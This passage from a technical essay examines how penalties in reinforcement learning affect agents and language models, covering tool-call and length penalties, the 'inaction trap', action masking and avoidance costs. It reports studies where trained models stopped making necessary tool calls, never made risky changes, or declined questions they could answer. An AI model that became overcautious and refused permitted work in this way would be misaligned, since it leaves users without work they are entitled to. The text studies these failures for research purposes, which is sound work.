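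Penalties reduce performance more on long tasks because they add up. A programming job that earns a reward of 1 and needs 200 shell commands is not worth doing if the penalty per command is more than 0.005. A job with ten commands loses only 0.05 at that rate. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a way round this for language models that call tools, which are outside programs such as a search engine or a calculator. Each task has a budget based on the number of calls in a reference solution, and only calls beyond the budget are penalised. With an allowance of 50%, a task that needs four calls has a budget of six. The budget counts calls rather than steps, so a model that correctly makes three calls at once is not penalised for two of them. The designer needs a reference solution for every task.

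Some actions, such as deleting files, spending money or calling tools, are useful for almost any goal. A designer who measures how useful they are on only one kind of job may badly underestimate their value. For example, an agent can summarise documents without spending money, but it needs to spend money to book a flight. A planner would weigh the penalty against the value of the new job, but a trained network may keep avoiding the action because it learned to do so on earlier jobs.

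A penalty for bad results can also discourage ambitious actions. In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) trained a robot to greet people in public places. It could wait, look at someone, wave or offer a handshake. A second network predicted whether a handshake, eye contact or a smile would follow. The robot received a reward of 1 if all three predictions were right and was penalised if all three were wrong. The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and human judges found the behaviour most acceptable at 0.1. High penalties made the robot less likely to wave or offer a handshake, because these actions change what people do next, which makes their responses harder to predict.

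### When a loss is worthwhile

Losing task reward is no failure if it prevents a greater harm. Suppose that each penalised action does h units of harm. By switching from A to B the agent prevents h(N_A − N_B) units, and it gives up at most λ(N_A − N_B) in task reward. The net benefit is therefore at least

(h − λ)(N_A − N_B)

If λ is no larger than h, this cannot be negative, so the penalty never leaves the building manager worse off. But if λ is 35 and each opening does only 5 units of harm, the robot gives up 20 units of value to prevent 5 units of harm, a net loss of 15.

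This guarantee fails if some actions in the class do more harm than others. Consider an agent that deletes 100 files in the course of a job. Ninety-nine of the deletions are harmless and each is worth 0.1 to the job. The other does 50 units of harm and is worth 10. The average harm is 0.5, so the designer sets the penalty λ at 0.5. The agent then gives up all 99 harmless deletions, because each is worth less than the penalty, and keeps the harmful one. It loses 9.9 in task reward and prevents no harm. The benefit of the penalty depends on the harm done by the actions the agent stops taking, which can be far below the average for the class. A later section covers agents that accept a loss to avoid a penalty when no harm was at stake.

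### Means and ends

Penalised actions are often means, useful to the agent only for what they lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied the opposite mistake, a reward function that rewards a means as if it were an end. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it receives no reward. From there it can reach an *instrumental goal*, where it receives a reward of −1 per step, and then a *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward M and leads back to the common state. The agent can also stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

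Suppose M is 100 and a full round takes 100 steps on average. Going round earns (100 − 1) / 100 = 0.99 per step. Now suppose the designer sees that the instrumental goal is useful and gives it a reward of 5 instead of −1. Under this faulty reward, going round earns 1.05 per step and staying at the instrumental goal earns 5. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

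Marklund and colleagues define such a faulty reward as a mixture of the true reward and the *value* of each state, which reflects the rewards the agent can expect later. They prove that even a small share of value in the mixture leads to the worst result if M is large enough and the agent takes long enough to leave the common state. They also cite an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder to fetch a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

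A penalty on a means is the opposite error, since it treats a useful step as bad in itself. But the result about small errors does not carry over, because a small penalty has no effect on the agent's behaviour. If each step at the instrumental goal carries a penalty of λ, a round earns M − 1 − λ, and the agent gives up only when λ is above 99. An agent that gives up stays in the common state and earns 0, which is poor but better than −1.

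The same difference appears outside the example. If the designer gives a bonus b for each action of some kind, the earlier argument limits the lost task reward to b(N_B − N_A), where N_A and N_B are the numbers of such actions in the old and new plans. N_B can be large because an agent can often repeat an action for as long as the run lasts. Under a penalty, the agent can only drop such actions from its old plan, so its loss is at most λN_A.

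Doing nothing can still be very bad. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In treatment, patients often face thoughts that trigger their compulsions and practise resisting the compulsions, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. An AI therapist rewarded for each short success might repeat the easy exercises forever and never cure anyone. If the designer instead penalised it for upsetting patients, it might avoid exposure therapy altogether, and the patients would be no better off.

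Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices between recordings of an agent's behaviour. Marklund and colleagues also proved that if people choose with later consequences in mind, a common version of this method can learn the value of each state instead of the reward. Their proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons between single steps, but it does not require the consequences to be good, so the result seems to apply to bad consequences too. If people reject recordings of the robot opening a fire door because they expect smoke to spread later, the learned reward may be low for the open door itself, and the designer would have penalised a class of actions without writing a rule.

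The theorem about small errors applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition is probably too strict for real learned rewards. They expect the problem to arise wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding ones are easy to revisit. With a penalty, the lost performance depends mainly on whether the agent has a good substitute for the penalised action, and hardly at all on how easily the action can be repeated.

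### Penalties on tool calls

Language models that use tools allow a direct test of these ideas, because a search or a calculation is sometimes essential and sometimes pointless. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each call subtracts λ. A planner makes a call only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than λ. With λ at 0.05, it skips calls that would raise that chance by less than five percentage points. If it makes an average of one call fewer per question than it would without the penalty, its accuracy can fall by at most five points. The harm from each call is the time, computing power and money it uses.

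Without a penalty, models learn to make many unnecessary tool calls. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search engine and rewarded it only for its answers. By step 50 of training it was searching on almost every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it had already found enough evidence. With a fixed penalty on every search, the model searched far less, but its accuracy fell below that of the unpenalised model and training collapsed at around step 250. A planner facing a modest penalty would have dropped only the redundant searches. Either this penalty was larger than the necessary searches were worth, or training failed to find the better policy.

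Tang and colleagues then penalised only the searches that seemed unnecessary. During training, the model tries each question both with and without the search engine. If it can answer reliably without searching, every search is penalised. If it succeeds only by searching, the penalty applies to any searches beyond the smallest number used in a correct attempt. If the evidence is unclear, there is no penalty. The penalised searches have to change as the model learns, because the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

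Across seven sets of questions, the new method averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question when used with the larger of the two models. HiPRAG, a rival method that also penalises unnecessary searches, averaged 49.8% with 2.19 searches. With the smaller model, the new method was more accurate than HiPRAG (45.8% against 43.6%) and searched less (1.13 searches against 1.89). The two methods differ in other ways too, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

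In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) penalised unnecessary tool calls. Their model attempts each question 16 times in training, at least twice without tools. A correct answer loses part of its reward if it uses more calls than the correct attempt with the fewest, and it loses more if the question is easy. With their usual settings, a correct answer with one extra call keeps about 92% of its reward if only two of the 16 attempts were right, and about 41% if 15 were right. When they removed the penalty and left the rest of the training unchanged, calls per question on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents, rose from 1.99 to 3.49, and the model's score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. On a set of mathematics problems, the number of calls hardly changed, and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.6%. Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty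 and found that a moderate one improved accuracy, while very strong ones could reduce it.

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, found a similar rise and fall in the accuracy of a model that answers questions about images. They reward making fewer tool calls only by comparing correct attempts with each other, so a wrong answer never gains from using fewer calls. As the weight on this reward rose from 0 to 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, accuracy on questions about scientific charts went from 51.0% to 52.7%, 54.1% and 51.5%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the highest weight discouraged necessary calls. The evidence is fairly weak, because the differences are small and the highest weight still beat zero weight on four of the five tests. On the remaining test the scores, in the same order, were 88.7%, 88.0%, 91.1% and 87.4%, which looks partly like noise.

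Rewarding only economy pushes an agent towards the inaction trap. *ASTRA* (2026) compares three rewards for tasks made up of several parts: the share of parts completed, the number of parts completed per tool call (economy), and a combination of the two. Suppose a task has four parts. An agent that completes one part with one call and then stops scores a perfect 1 for economy, while an agent that completes all four with five calls scores only 0.8. Under the combined reward, the first agent gets 0.4 and the second gets about 0.89. In the experiments, the combined reward avoided both overuse of tools and excessive caution.

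Penalising only unnecessary calls requires a way to recognise them. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to choose tools from superficial cues in the wording of a request. The researchers used a small language model, GPT-5 Nano, to judge whether a tool was needed, and based part of the reward on its judgements. This removed the agents' reliance on those cues without reducing task performance. The tests used artificial data, and the researchers note that the judge may itself be biased.

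### Penalties on long answers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and long reasoning is slow and expensive. To shorten it, developers can penalise each token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) derives that under a fixed penalty per token, the model should stop when further reasoning would add less to its expected accuracy than the penalty subtracts, which happens before accuracy reaches its maximum. The paper treats this as stopping too early and proposes rewarding length at first, then penalising it once accuracy has settled. But if the penalty matches the time and money the tokens take, the designer should want the model to stop at that point.

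Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalised length only in correct answers. A correct answer earns 1 − αf, where f runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for answers that are long compared with other correct answers to the same question. A wrong answer earns nothing. Since α is below 1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, however long it is. They proved that this penalty does not reduce accuracy in an idealised setting where every question has a correct answer and the model can learn to give it every time.

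Longer reasoning may improve a real model's chances of answering correctly. Suppose that long reasoning gives a correct answer 90% of the time and has an f of 0.73, while short reasoning gives one 80% of the time and has an f of 0.27. With α at 0.2, long reasoning earns 0.77 on average and short reasoning earns 0.76. With α at 0.4, long reasoning earns 0.64 and short reasoning earns 0.71. The break-even value of α is about 0.23, above which short reasoning earns more even though it produces more wrong answers.

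In Arora and Zanette's experiments, an α of 0.1 shortened the larger model's answers on competition mathematics problems from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), an α of 0.2 shortened answers from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by two points. Answers shortened most where long reasoning was least useful. Compared with the same training without a penalty, an α of 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on school-level problems but only 22% on AIME. The highest value, 0.4, lowered accuracy more, which Arora and Zanette attribute to answers shortening faster than the model could adapt.

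The clearest evidence of a severe loss comes from Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*. Their training keeps a record of the shortest correct solution the model has found to each problem. A correct answer earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than the record, and a smaller amount if it is longer. A wrong answer earns 0. The researchers varied the reward for long correct answers in a small model and tested it on AIME and on an easier set of problems, MATH-500:

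| Reward for a long correct answer | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |

Before this training, the model scored 27.9% on AIME with about 12,000 tokens per answer and 81.0% on MATH-500 with about 4,600. In the bottom row, the penalty takes away the whole reward, so a long correct answer gets no more reward than a wrong one. The model then has no incentive to try problems it can solve only at length. Accuracy fell much faster on the harder problems as the penalty grew, although on one other test the model did better at 0.5 than at 0.7. Bian and colleagues did not include the same training without a length penalty in their comparison, so their results do not show how much the mildest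 penalty reduced accuracy.

Two other studies found smaller effects. In *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a stronger penalty at first raised accuracy on MATH-500 by removing redundant reasoning, but on AIME 2025 accuracy fell from 24.9% to 23.1% as the penalty increased. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a very strong penalty made answers much shorter but left the model little better than before training. Weakening the penalty improved performance up to a point, after which answers kept getting longer with almost no further gain.

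The loss can also be sudden. According to *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs. The larger of the study's two models could shorten its reasoning on school-level problems by 90% and still answer correctly. A designer who set the penalty using only those problems would not have seen the losses on harder ones.

### Games in which harmful actions earn points

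An earlier paper, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), tested whether agents could avoid harmful actions that helped them win. It introduced a benchmark of 25 text adventure games, which often reward bad behaviour, and labelled the actions in them as morally good or bad. The researchers used a language model to judge each possible action, and lowered the agent's estimate of an action's value if the model considered it immoral. The agents behaved better without losing game progress. But on average they completed only a few per cent of each game, so the result is little evidence of how agents would perform when harmful actions become necessary later on.

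*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, introduced a larger benchmark called MACHIAVELLI. It contains 134 games in which the player chooses how a story continues, with labels for harms such as deception and the pursuit of power. Agents trained to score points tended to do more harm. Steering them with moral judgements from language models improved the balance between points and harm, though some conflict remained. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) later used the benchmark in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, where they steered already trained agents by adjusting their choices during play.

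In *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Carmel and Katz (2023) measured how much a penalty reduced performance in the game Snake, where the player steers a growing snake towards apples without hitting a wall or its own body. Their agent sometimes turned away from an apple it was already approaching, although no obstacle was nearby. They trained a decision tree, a classifier made of yes-or-no questions, to recognise these moves and trigger the penalty. At the harshest setting, these moves carried a penalty of 10 instead of the usual 1. The unwanted turns fell by about 93% and the average reward by about 1.5%.

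In the other two tests, the penalised behaviour did not help with the task. One agent controlled traffic lights and sometimes gave a green light to empty lanes while cars queued elsewhere. A penalty reduced this by about 89%, and the agent's reward rose. The other agent managed the flow of data through a computer network and sometimes slowed the flow when conditions were nearly perfect. A penalty reduced these mistakes by about 60%, with no loss of performance.

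The loss in Snake was probably small because Carmel and Katz defined the penalised class narrowly. The snake often has to turn away from an apple when a wall or its own body is in the way, and their definition excluded those turns. The recent work on tool calls applies the same idea to language models by trying to penalise only unnecessary calls.

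## How penalties affect an agent that is still learning

A planner gives up at most λ in task reward for each penalised action it avoids, because it can compare every available plan. An agent that is still learning can compare only the behaviour it has tried, so it may settle on a policy far worse than the best one if it has been penalised many times and has rarely finished the task.

### The inaction trap

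Suppose an untrained robot leaves its bay and wanders for about 30 steps. It delivers the parcel on 45% of runs and opens the fire door on 50%. Without a penalty, its average return is 45 − 30 = 15. With λ at 50, the average falls to 15 − 25 = −10, while staying in the bay earns 0. The detour would return 70, but the robot has not learned it yet. Leaving the bay less often immediately raises its average return but gives it fewer chances to discover the detour. The outcome depends on whether the robot learns to avoid the door before it learns to stay in the bay.

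Developers now often use *group-relative* training for language-model agents. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the training procedure calculates each attempt's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from that attempt's reward. The actions in an attempt become more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every attempt earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, a problem that *RC-GRPO* (2026) also analyses. This happens often on hard tasks. For example, a model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group 92% of the time.

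With a penalty of 0.5 for each destructive command, four failed attempts at a software repair can receive different rewards. One attempt runs two destructive commands and receives −1, two run one each and receive −0.5, and the last does nothing and receives 0. The average is −0.5, so the idle attempt has the highest advantage, +0.5, and training makes idleness more likely. A serious but failed attempt with no destructive commands would also have received 0, but an untrained model may produce few of those.

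Li and Shi explain this through the variance of the rewards within a group. For a penalty, with O as the outcome reward and N as the number of penalised actions, their formula becomes

Var(O − λN) = Var(O) + λ²Var(N) − 2λCov(O, N)

When all attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, O is the same for every attempt, so only the λ²Var(N) term of the reward's variance remains and the model can learn only from the penalty. When all succeed, the penalty helps, because it favours the attempts with the fewest violations and there are no idle attempts in the group to reward.

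### Separate signals for penalties and outcomes

Li and Shi's method, RLVP, keeps the outcome reward and adds a second signal for individual actions. A violation incurs a penalty of λ, and an action that meets an obligation, such as checking a precondition before making a change, receives a credit of β. Penalties and credits apply only to the text of the relevant action, while the outcome reward applies to the whole attempt. The training procedure scales the two signals separately before combining them, so that neither dominates. It also starts with a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour, and it phases out the penalties and credits once the agent reliably complies.

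The experiments used simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as "do not repeat a request that was just refused". Agents trained only on outcomes learned the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding the second signal cut violations almost to zero, and task success stayed high. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they had not become passive.

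The more realistic test used TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types real shell commands. The penalty applied to destructive commands. These are averages over five training runs of a small model, with standard deviations:

| | With the penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 0.66 ± 0.63 | 3.71 ± 0.52 |
| Task success | 0.097 ± 0.060 | 0.122 ± 0.076 |
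| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The fall in violations is large and clear, but the evidence on task success is much weaker. Both groups failed about nine tasks in ten, so there was little success for the penalty to reduce. The difference of 0.025 is within the variation between runs, but it is also a fifth of the unpenalised agents' success rate, and five runs are too few to rule out a real loss of that size. Li and Shi also chose to penalise actions they considered irrelevant to success, so the experiment does not show that an agent can give up useful actions without succeeding less often. They acknowledge the low success rate and name a test on a highly capable model as an important next step.

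In another experiment, the researchers trained a larger model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. One version received a penalty for each faulty step and no reward for a finished proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs. A planner would not have proved theorems either, since attempting a proof under that reward could only lose points. When the researchers added a reward for good steps, the success rate still collapsed in two runs but reached 100% in the third.

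A result from a customer-service benchmark is more worrying for designers who penalise apparently harmless classes of action. The agent works for an airline and must decide which changes a customer is entitled to. Li and Shi trained it with general rules of good practice, including one to confirm before making a risky tool call. Within a few training rounds the agent had stopped making such calls, although training on the outcome alone worked. An agent can follow the rule by confirming a change and then making it, but it can also comply by never making the change, which was easier to learn. Rules drawn from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, did not cause a collapse, but on average they did not beat outcome-only training either.

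### Four design rules

Li and Shi recommend penalising specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. An agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps at all. They summarise this as penalising commission and not omission, which seems too strong. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) penalises a model for answering without a tool when the correct solution requires one. In a representative run, the share of attempts with no tool call fell from 10–15% to nearly zero by the fiftieth update. A program can check for a missing tool call as easily as for a forbidden command, and an agent cannot avoid this penalty by doing nothing. However, the designer must know which tasks require a tool.

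The outcome reward should also remain the agent's main reason to act, and the penalty should affect only how it acts. The Lean experiment shows what happens otherwise.

Their third rule is to pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action. The robot can't learn where to go instead from a penalty on the fire door, but it can from a small reward for turning into the other corridor. In Li and Shi's tests, agents learned more slowly and less steadily without the credit. But the robot could collect the credit repeatedly by walking in and out of the corridor. Li and Shi found that agents drifted towards long, over-compliant episodes if the extra signals stayed on after they were no longer needed.

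Finally, the agent must be able to find the compliant behaviour, and the target must be hard to fake. In one task, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even with the rule in its instructions, so it never earned the credit for reading it. Every method based on reward alone scored zero. A single scripted demonstration led to a 100% success rate on new versions of the task.

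With these precautions, an agent can learn something even when it never succeeds. Li and Shi trained a model on software repairs that were too hard for it. With outcome rewards alone, it took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With penalties and credits, it reached 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, though it still repaired essentially nothing. Some of that increase is to be expected, because the credits rewarded running tests and making edits. But the model also made fewer untested edits and repeated failed commands less often, and only the penalties targeted those behaviours.

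### When the penalised action is useful

Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) penalised an action that their model needed. In *Translate-R1*, they trained a small language model to answer questions in 22 languages and let it call a translation tool up to twice per question. Without a penalty, it answered 76.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly in languages with little training data, such as Hausa and Quechua. With a penalty of 0.1 per call, it almost stopped translating, and its accuracy was 48.7%, about the same as before training.

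The penalty for two calls is at most 0.2, so a planner would give up at most 20 percentage points of accuracy to avoid it. This model lost 27, and would have earned more reward by translating as before and taking the penalty.

Jayarao and colleagues attribute the collapse to lucky guesses. If four of eight attempts at a question skip the translation and guess among four options, at least one of those guesses will be right 68% of the time. A correct guess earns the same reward as a correct translated attempt, without the penalty, so training favours it. The model then translates less and guesses more, which produces more lucky guesses. To fix this, the researchers penalised translation only when at least six of the eight attempts were correct without it, which guessing rarely achieves. Accuracy recovered to 74.5%, and the model made fewer translations than the unpenalised one.

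Changing the size of the original penalty did not help, since values from 0.05 to 0.3 all led to the same low level of tool use. One possible reason is that many group-relative methods divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels out the penalty's size when only the penalty separates the attempts. In the software repair example, the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the idle attempt's advantage becomes 0.5 / 0.35, or about 1.4. If λ were 0.005 instead of 0.5, the rewards and the standard deviation would both be 100 times smaller, and the advantage would still be about 1.4.

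This step can also make a penalty too weak. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied models that earn 1 for a correct answer, lose λ for a wrong one and get 0 for declining to answer. A planner answers if its chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 82% when λ is 4.5. But when the model declines so often that at most one attempt in a group of G gives an answer, the division makes that answer's advantage √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is. Training then encourages the model to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, as if the penalty were 1.

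Designers can also protect useful actions by changing what the attempts are compared with. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to make fewer tool calls, but a version trained with a conventional reward for doing so drifted towards making none. They added one stored, successful attempt to every group. If four new attempts all fail and score 0 while the stored one scores 1, the average is 0.2, so each failure, including one with no calls, has an advantage of −0.2 rather than 0. They also gave failed attempts partial credit for the evidence they had gathered, so an attempt with no calls earned none. The number of calls stayed well above zero at all three model sizes they tried.

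### How suppression spreads to new situations

A penalty can also affect how the agent acts in situations it has never met. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update that makes an action less likely in one state often makes it less likely in similar states. Suppose the robot spends its early training in a wing where all the doors are fire doors. Each penalty for opening one makes "open the door" less likely. When the robot later needs to open ordinary office doors, it may hardly ever try.

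Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analysed this effect for *invalid* actions, which achieve nothing in the current state, such as descending stairs where there are none. Let s\* be a state that the agent has not yet visited, in which action a is valid. If the agent has n actions and starts out equally likely to take each, then

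π(a | s\*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

where π(a | s\*) is the probability of taking the action in that state and K is the total suppression so far. Each training update adds to K the amount

κ = η φ(s\*) · E[c(s) φ(s)]

Here η is the learning rate, φ(s) is the list of numbers the network uses to represent state s, and E is an average over the states the agent visits. The product of φ(s\*) and φ(s) is large when the network represents the two states similarly. The weight c(s) is the probability that the agent tries the action in state s, multiplied by how much worse the action is than the agent's average behaviour there. With 43 actions, this probability starts at 2.3% and is below 0.016% once K reaches 5.

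The proof requires that the action be worse than some valid alternative in every visited state, and that the new state's representation overlap with the weighted average of the visited states' representations. It also assumes that representations stay fixed during training, which is not true of most networks. Because c(s) includes the probability of trying the action, suppression slows as the action becomes rare. The bound is exponential in K, but the probability need not fall by the same proportion at each update.

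The experiments matched the prediction. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the player must descend ladders to reach new floors. When agents were free to choose invalid actions, their probability of descending when it was possible fell from about 2.3% to less than 0.01% within 50 million frames, and stayed below 1% for over 100 million. In a game of corridors and closed doors, their probability of opening a door when next to one fell from about 9% to less than 0.1%. Agents restricted to valid actions took both actions readily. The unrestricted agents eventually recovered. With the strongest network, they finished with a score of 43.9 in Craftax, against 45.6 for the restricted agents, so most of the harm was a delay in learning.

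Invalid actions in Craftax wasted a turn but carried no penalty, and the corridor game's default penalty was only 0.01. The experiments therefore show that suppression spreads, but not how much a penalty adds to it. According to the formula, a penalty should make suppression worse because it increases c(s).

Che and colleagues found the same kind of spread in language models that lose reward for wrong answers. They trained a small model on a mixture of questions it could usually answer and questions it could not, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. They then tested it on 500 new questions of the easier kind. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, yet when they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control experiment that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only,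 the median stayed at 1.000, which shows that the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

Such a model recovers slowly, if at all. Each update to its tendency to answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.008 when p is 0.008. Developers usually add a term to the training objective that pulls the model towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues proved that the same factor weakens this pull. A larger model stayed silent for roughly 6,000 steps before answering again, and the small one never recovered. The collapse is also easy to mistake for progress, because the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero.

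Removing the option to decline during training avoided the problem. The model had to answer every question and report its confidence. It earned reward for correct answers and for accurate confidence. After training, the designer can withhold low-confidence answers.

### Masking instead of penalising

If the designer removes the forbidden actions from the agent's options, there are no penalties to spread and no reason to avoid acting. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compared this with penalties in a simple strategy game. The agent had to pick a unit on the map and order it to harvest resources. Most picks were invalid, because most squares held no unit under its control. On the largest map, a random pick was valid only 0.34% of the time. The researchers counted a return of 40 as solving the task. These are the average returns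 at the end of training:

| Map | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40 |

On the smallest map, the mildest penalty worked as well as masking. Agents given the harshest penalty fell into the inaction trap, making no invalid picks but harvesting nothing. On the larger maps, agents failed even without a penalty, so the main difficulty there was finding a useful action among many useless ones. Penalties didn't help with this because they only taught the agents what to avoid.

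An agent trained with a mask may depend on it. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, point out that such an agent does not learn the restriction and still needs an external mask after training. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask, returns fell from 40 to between 17 and 34. In Zabounidis and colleagues' Craftax test, the score fell from 45.6 to −0.9. They then trained the network to predict which actions were valid as well as to play, and used its predictions as the mask. This raised the score without the true mask to 43.2. A robot trained with the fire door locked would have the same weakness, and might go through the door if someone left it unlocked.

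Masking is impossible when nobody can tell whether an action belongs to the class until the agent has taken it. For example, a statement to a caller may become misleading only because of what follows. Masking also requires control over the agent's options wherever the agent operates, and a simulator may supply information about valid actions that real hardware does not. Even where masking is possible, it is unsuitable if the action is sometimes worth its harm, as on the day builders block the corridor.

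### Trained networks compared with planners

The planner's best response shows what a penalty would lead to if training found the best policy. Trained agents can come close to this response when the penalised actions are irrelevant to the task, as Li and Shi's agents did in the simulated tasks. When the actions are useful, it is a much less reliable guide. The translation model lost more than any planner could, and changing λ sixfold did not change the result. A designer can still use the break-even penalty to rule out values that would be too large even for a perfect learner, but only a test of the trained network can show that a smaller value is safe.

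Turner's argument that reward strengthens habits without becoming the network's goal fits some of these findings well. The silent model in Che and colleagues' experiment could answer the easy questions, and doing so would have raised its reward. A network that was trying to maximise reward and knew how the scoring worked would have answered them, but this one had acquired a general habit of declining. The result is not conclusive, because a model that wanted reward but misjudged the scoring could behave the same way. The experiment also used fairly small models, and a model that reasons explicitly about rewards, as OpenAI's o3 did during training, might weigh a penalty much as a planner would.

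A trained network no longer responds to changes in λ, but designers can recover some of the planner's flexibility by training the network under several penalties, with an input that indicates which one applies. Ye and colleagues did this with a prompt tag that marked tool calls as cheap or expensive. After training, the same network made fewer calls under the "expensive" tag.

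## Paying to avoid a penalty that applies only on a technicality

When the robot takes the detour, it gives up 20 in task reward, but keeping the fire door shut adds some safety. Sometimes, though, a *technical trigger* occurs, meaning that the penalty applies even though the harm behind the rule is absent. An agent may still give up task reward to avoid the penalty in these cases, without making anything safer.

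### The propped-open door

Suppose the designer finds that the door sensor misses robots that go through a fire door someone else has left open. A new trigger subtracts 50 from the reward of any robot that passes through the doorway, unless a member of staff has just opened the door with a badge. One morning, staff prop the door open to move furniture, and one of them stands beside it, ready to shut it if the alarm sounds. A passing robot would not add to the danger. But nobody has used a badge for an hour, so the robot would still incur the penalty.

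If the robot waits 12 steps, someone will close the door and reopen it with a badge. It has three plans:

| Plan | Task reward | Return with λ = 8 | Return with λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight through | 90 | 82 | 40 |
| Wait, then walk through | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Take the detour | 70 | 70 | 70 |

With λ at 50, the robot waits and earns 78, although walking straight through would have earned 90 in task reward and harmed nobody. With λ at 8, it walks through and incurs the penalty.

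### When avoidance is worth its cost

The task reward that an agent gives up to keep the trigger from firing is its *avoidance cost*, c. Suppose a plan earns J and has a probability p of incurring the penalty, and a precaution lowers that probability to q. The expected return is J − λp without the precaution and J − c − λq with it. The agent therefore takes the precaution if

c < λ(p − q)

For the waiting robot, p is 1, q is 0 and c is 12, so it waits whenever λ is above 12. If the badge reader missed half of all openings, waiting would lower the probability only to 0.5. With λ at 50, waiting would still beat walking straight through, because it would reduce the expected penalty by 25, which is more than 12. But the detour removes the whole penalty and has a c of 20, so the robot would take that instead. When an agent has several precautions to choose from, it picks the one with the largest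 value of λ(p − q) − c.

The penalty is a subtraction in the robot's calculation and uses up no resources, so a delivery that incurs it is still worth 90 to the building manager. Waiting to avoid the penalty uses time and battery power. When the designer raises λ from 8 to 50, the robot waits, which reduces the delivery's value to the manager from 90 to 78 without making the building any safer.

Economists have studied the same problem in the design of fines. In the model in Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990), the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best, because offenders can spend resources to reduce their chance of getting caught. Otherwise, a very high fine with few inspectors can look like the cheapest deterrent, since collecting a fine costs much less than catching offenders. Malik's offenders have done something wrong, whereas the robot at the propped-open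 door is avoiding a charge for something harmless.

The robot never wastes more than it would under the least wasteful plan that is certain to avoid the penalty. It can always wait 12 steps, so it never gives up more than 12, even if λ is 5,000. But if each precaution only reduces the risk, waste can keep growing with λ. Suppose a faulty sensor penalises the robot on 1% of its runs, and each one-step check halves the remaining risk. With λ at 50, the first check would reduce the expected penalty by only 0.25, so the robot makes none. With λ at 1,000 it makes three checks, and with λ at a million it makes 13. The growth would stop only if the robot had a plan with no risk, such as a detour that avoids every faulty sensor.

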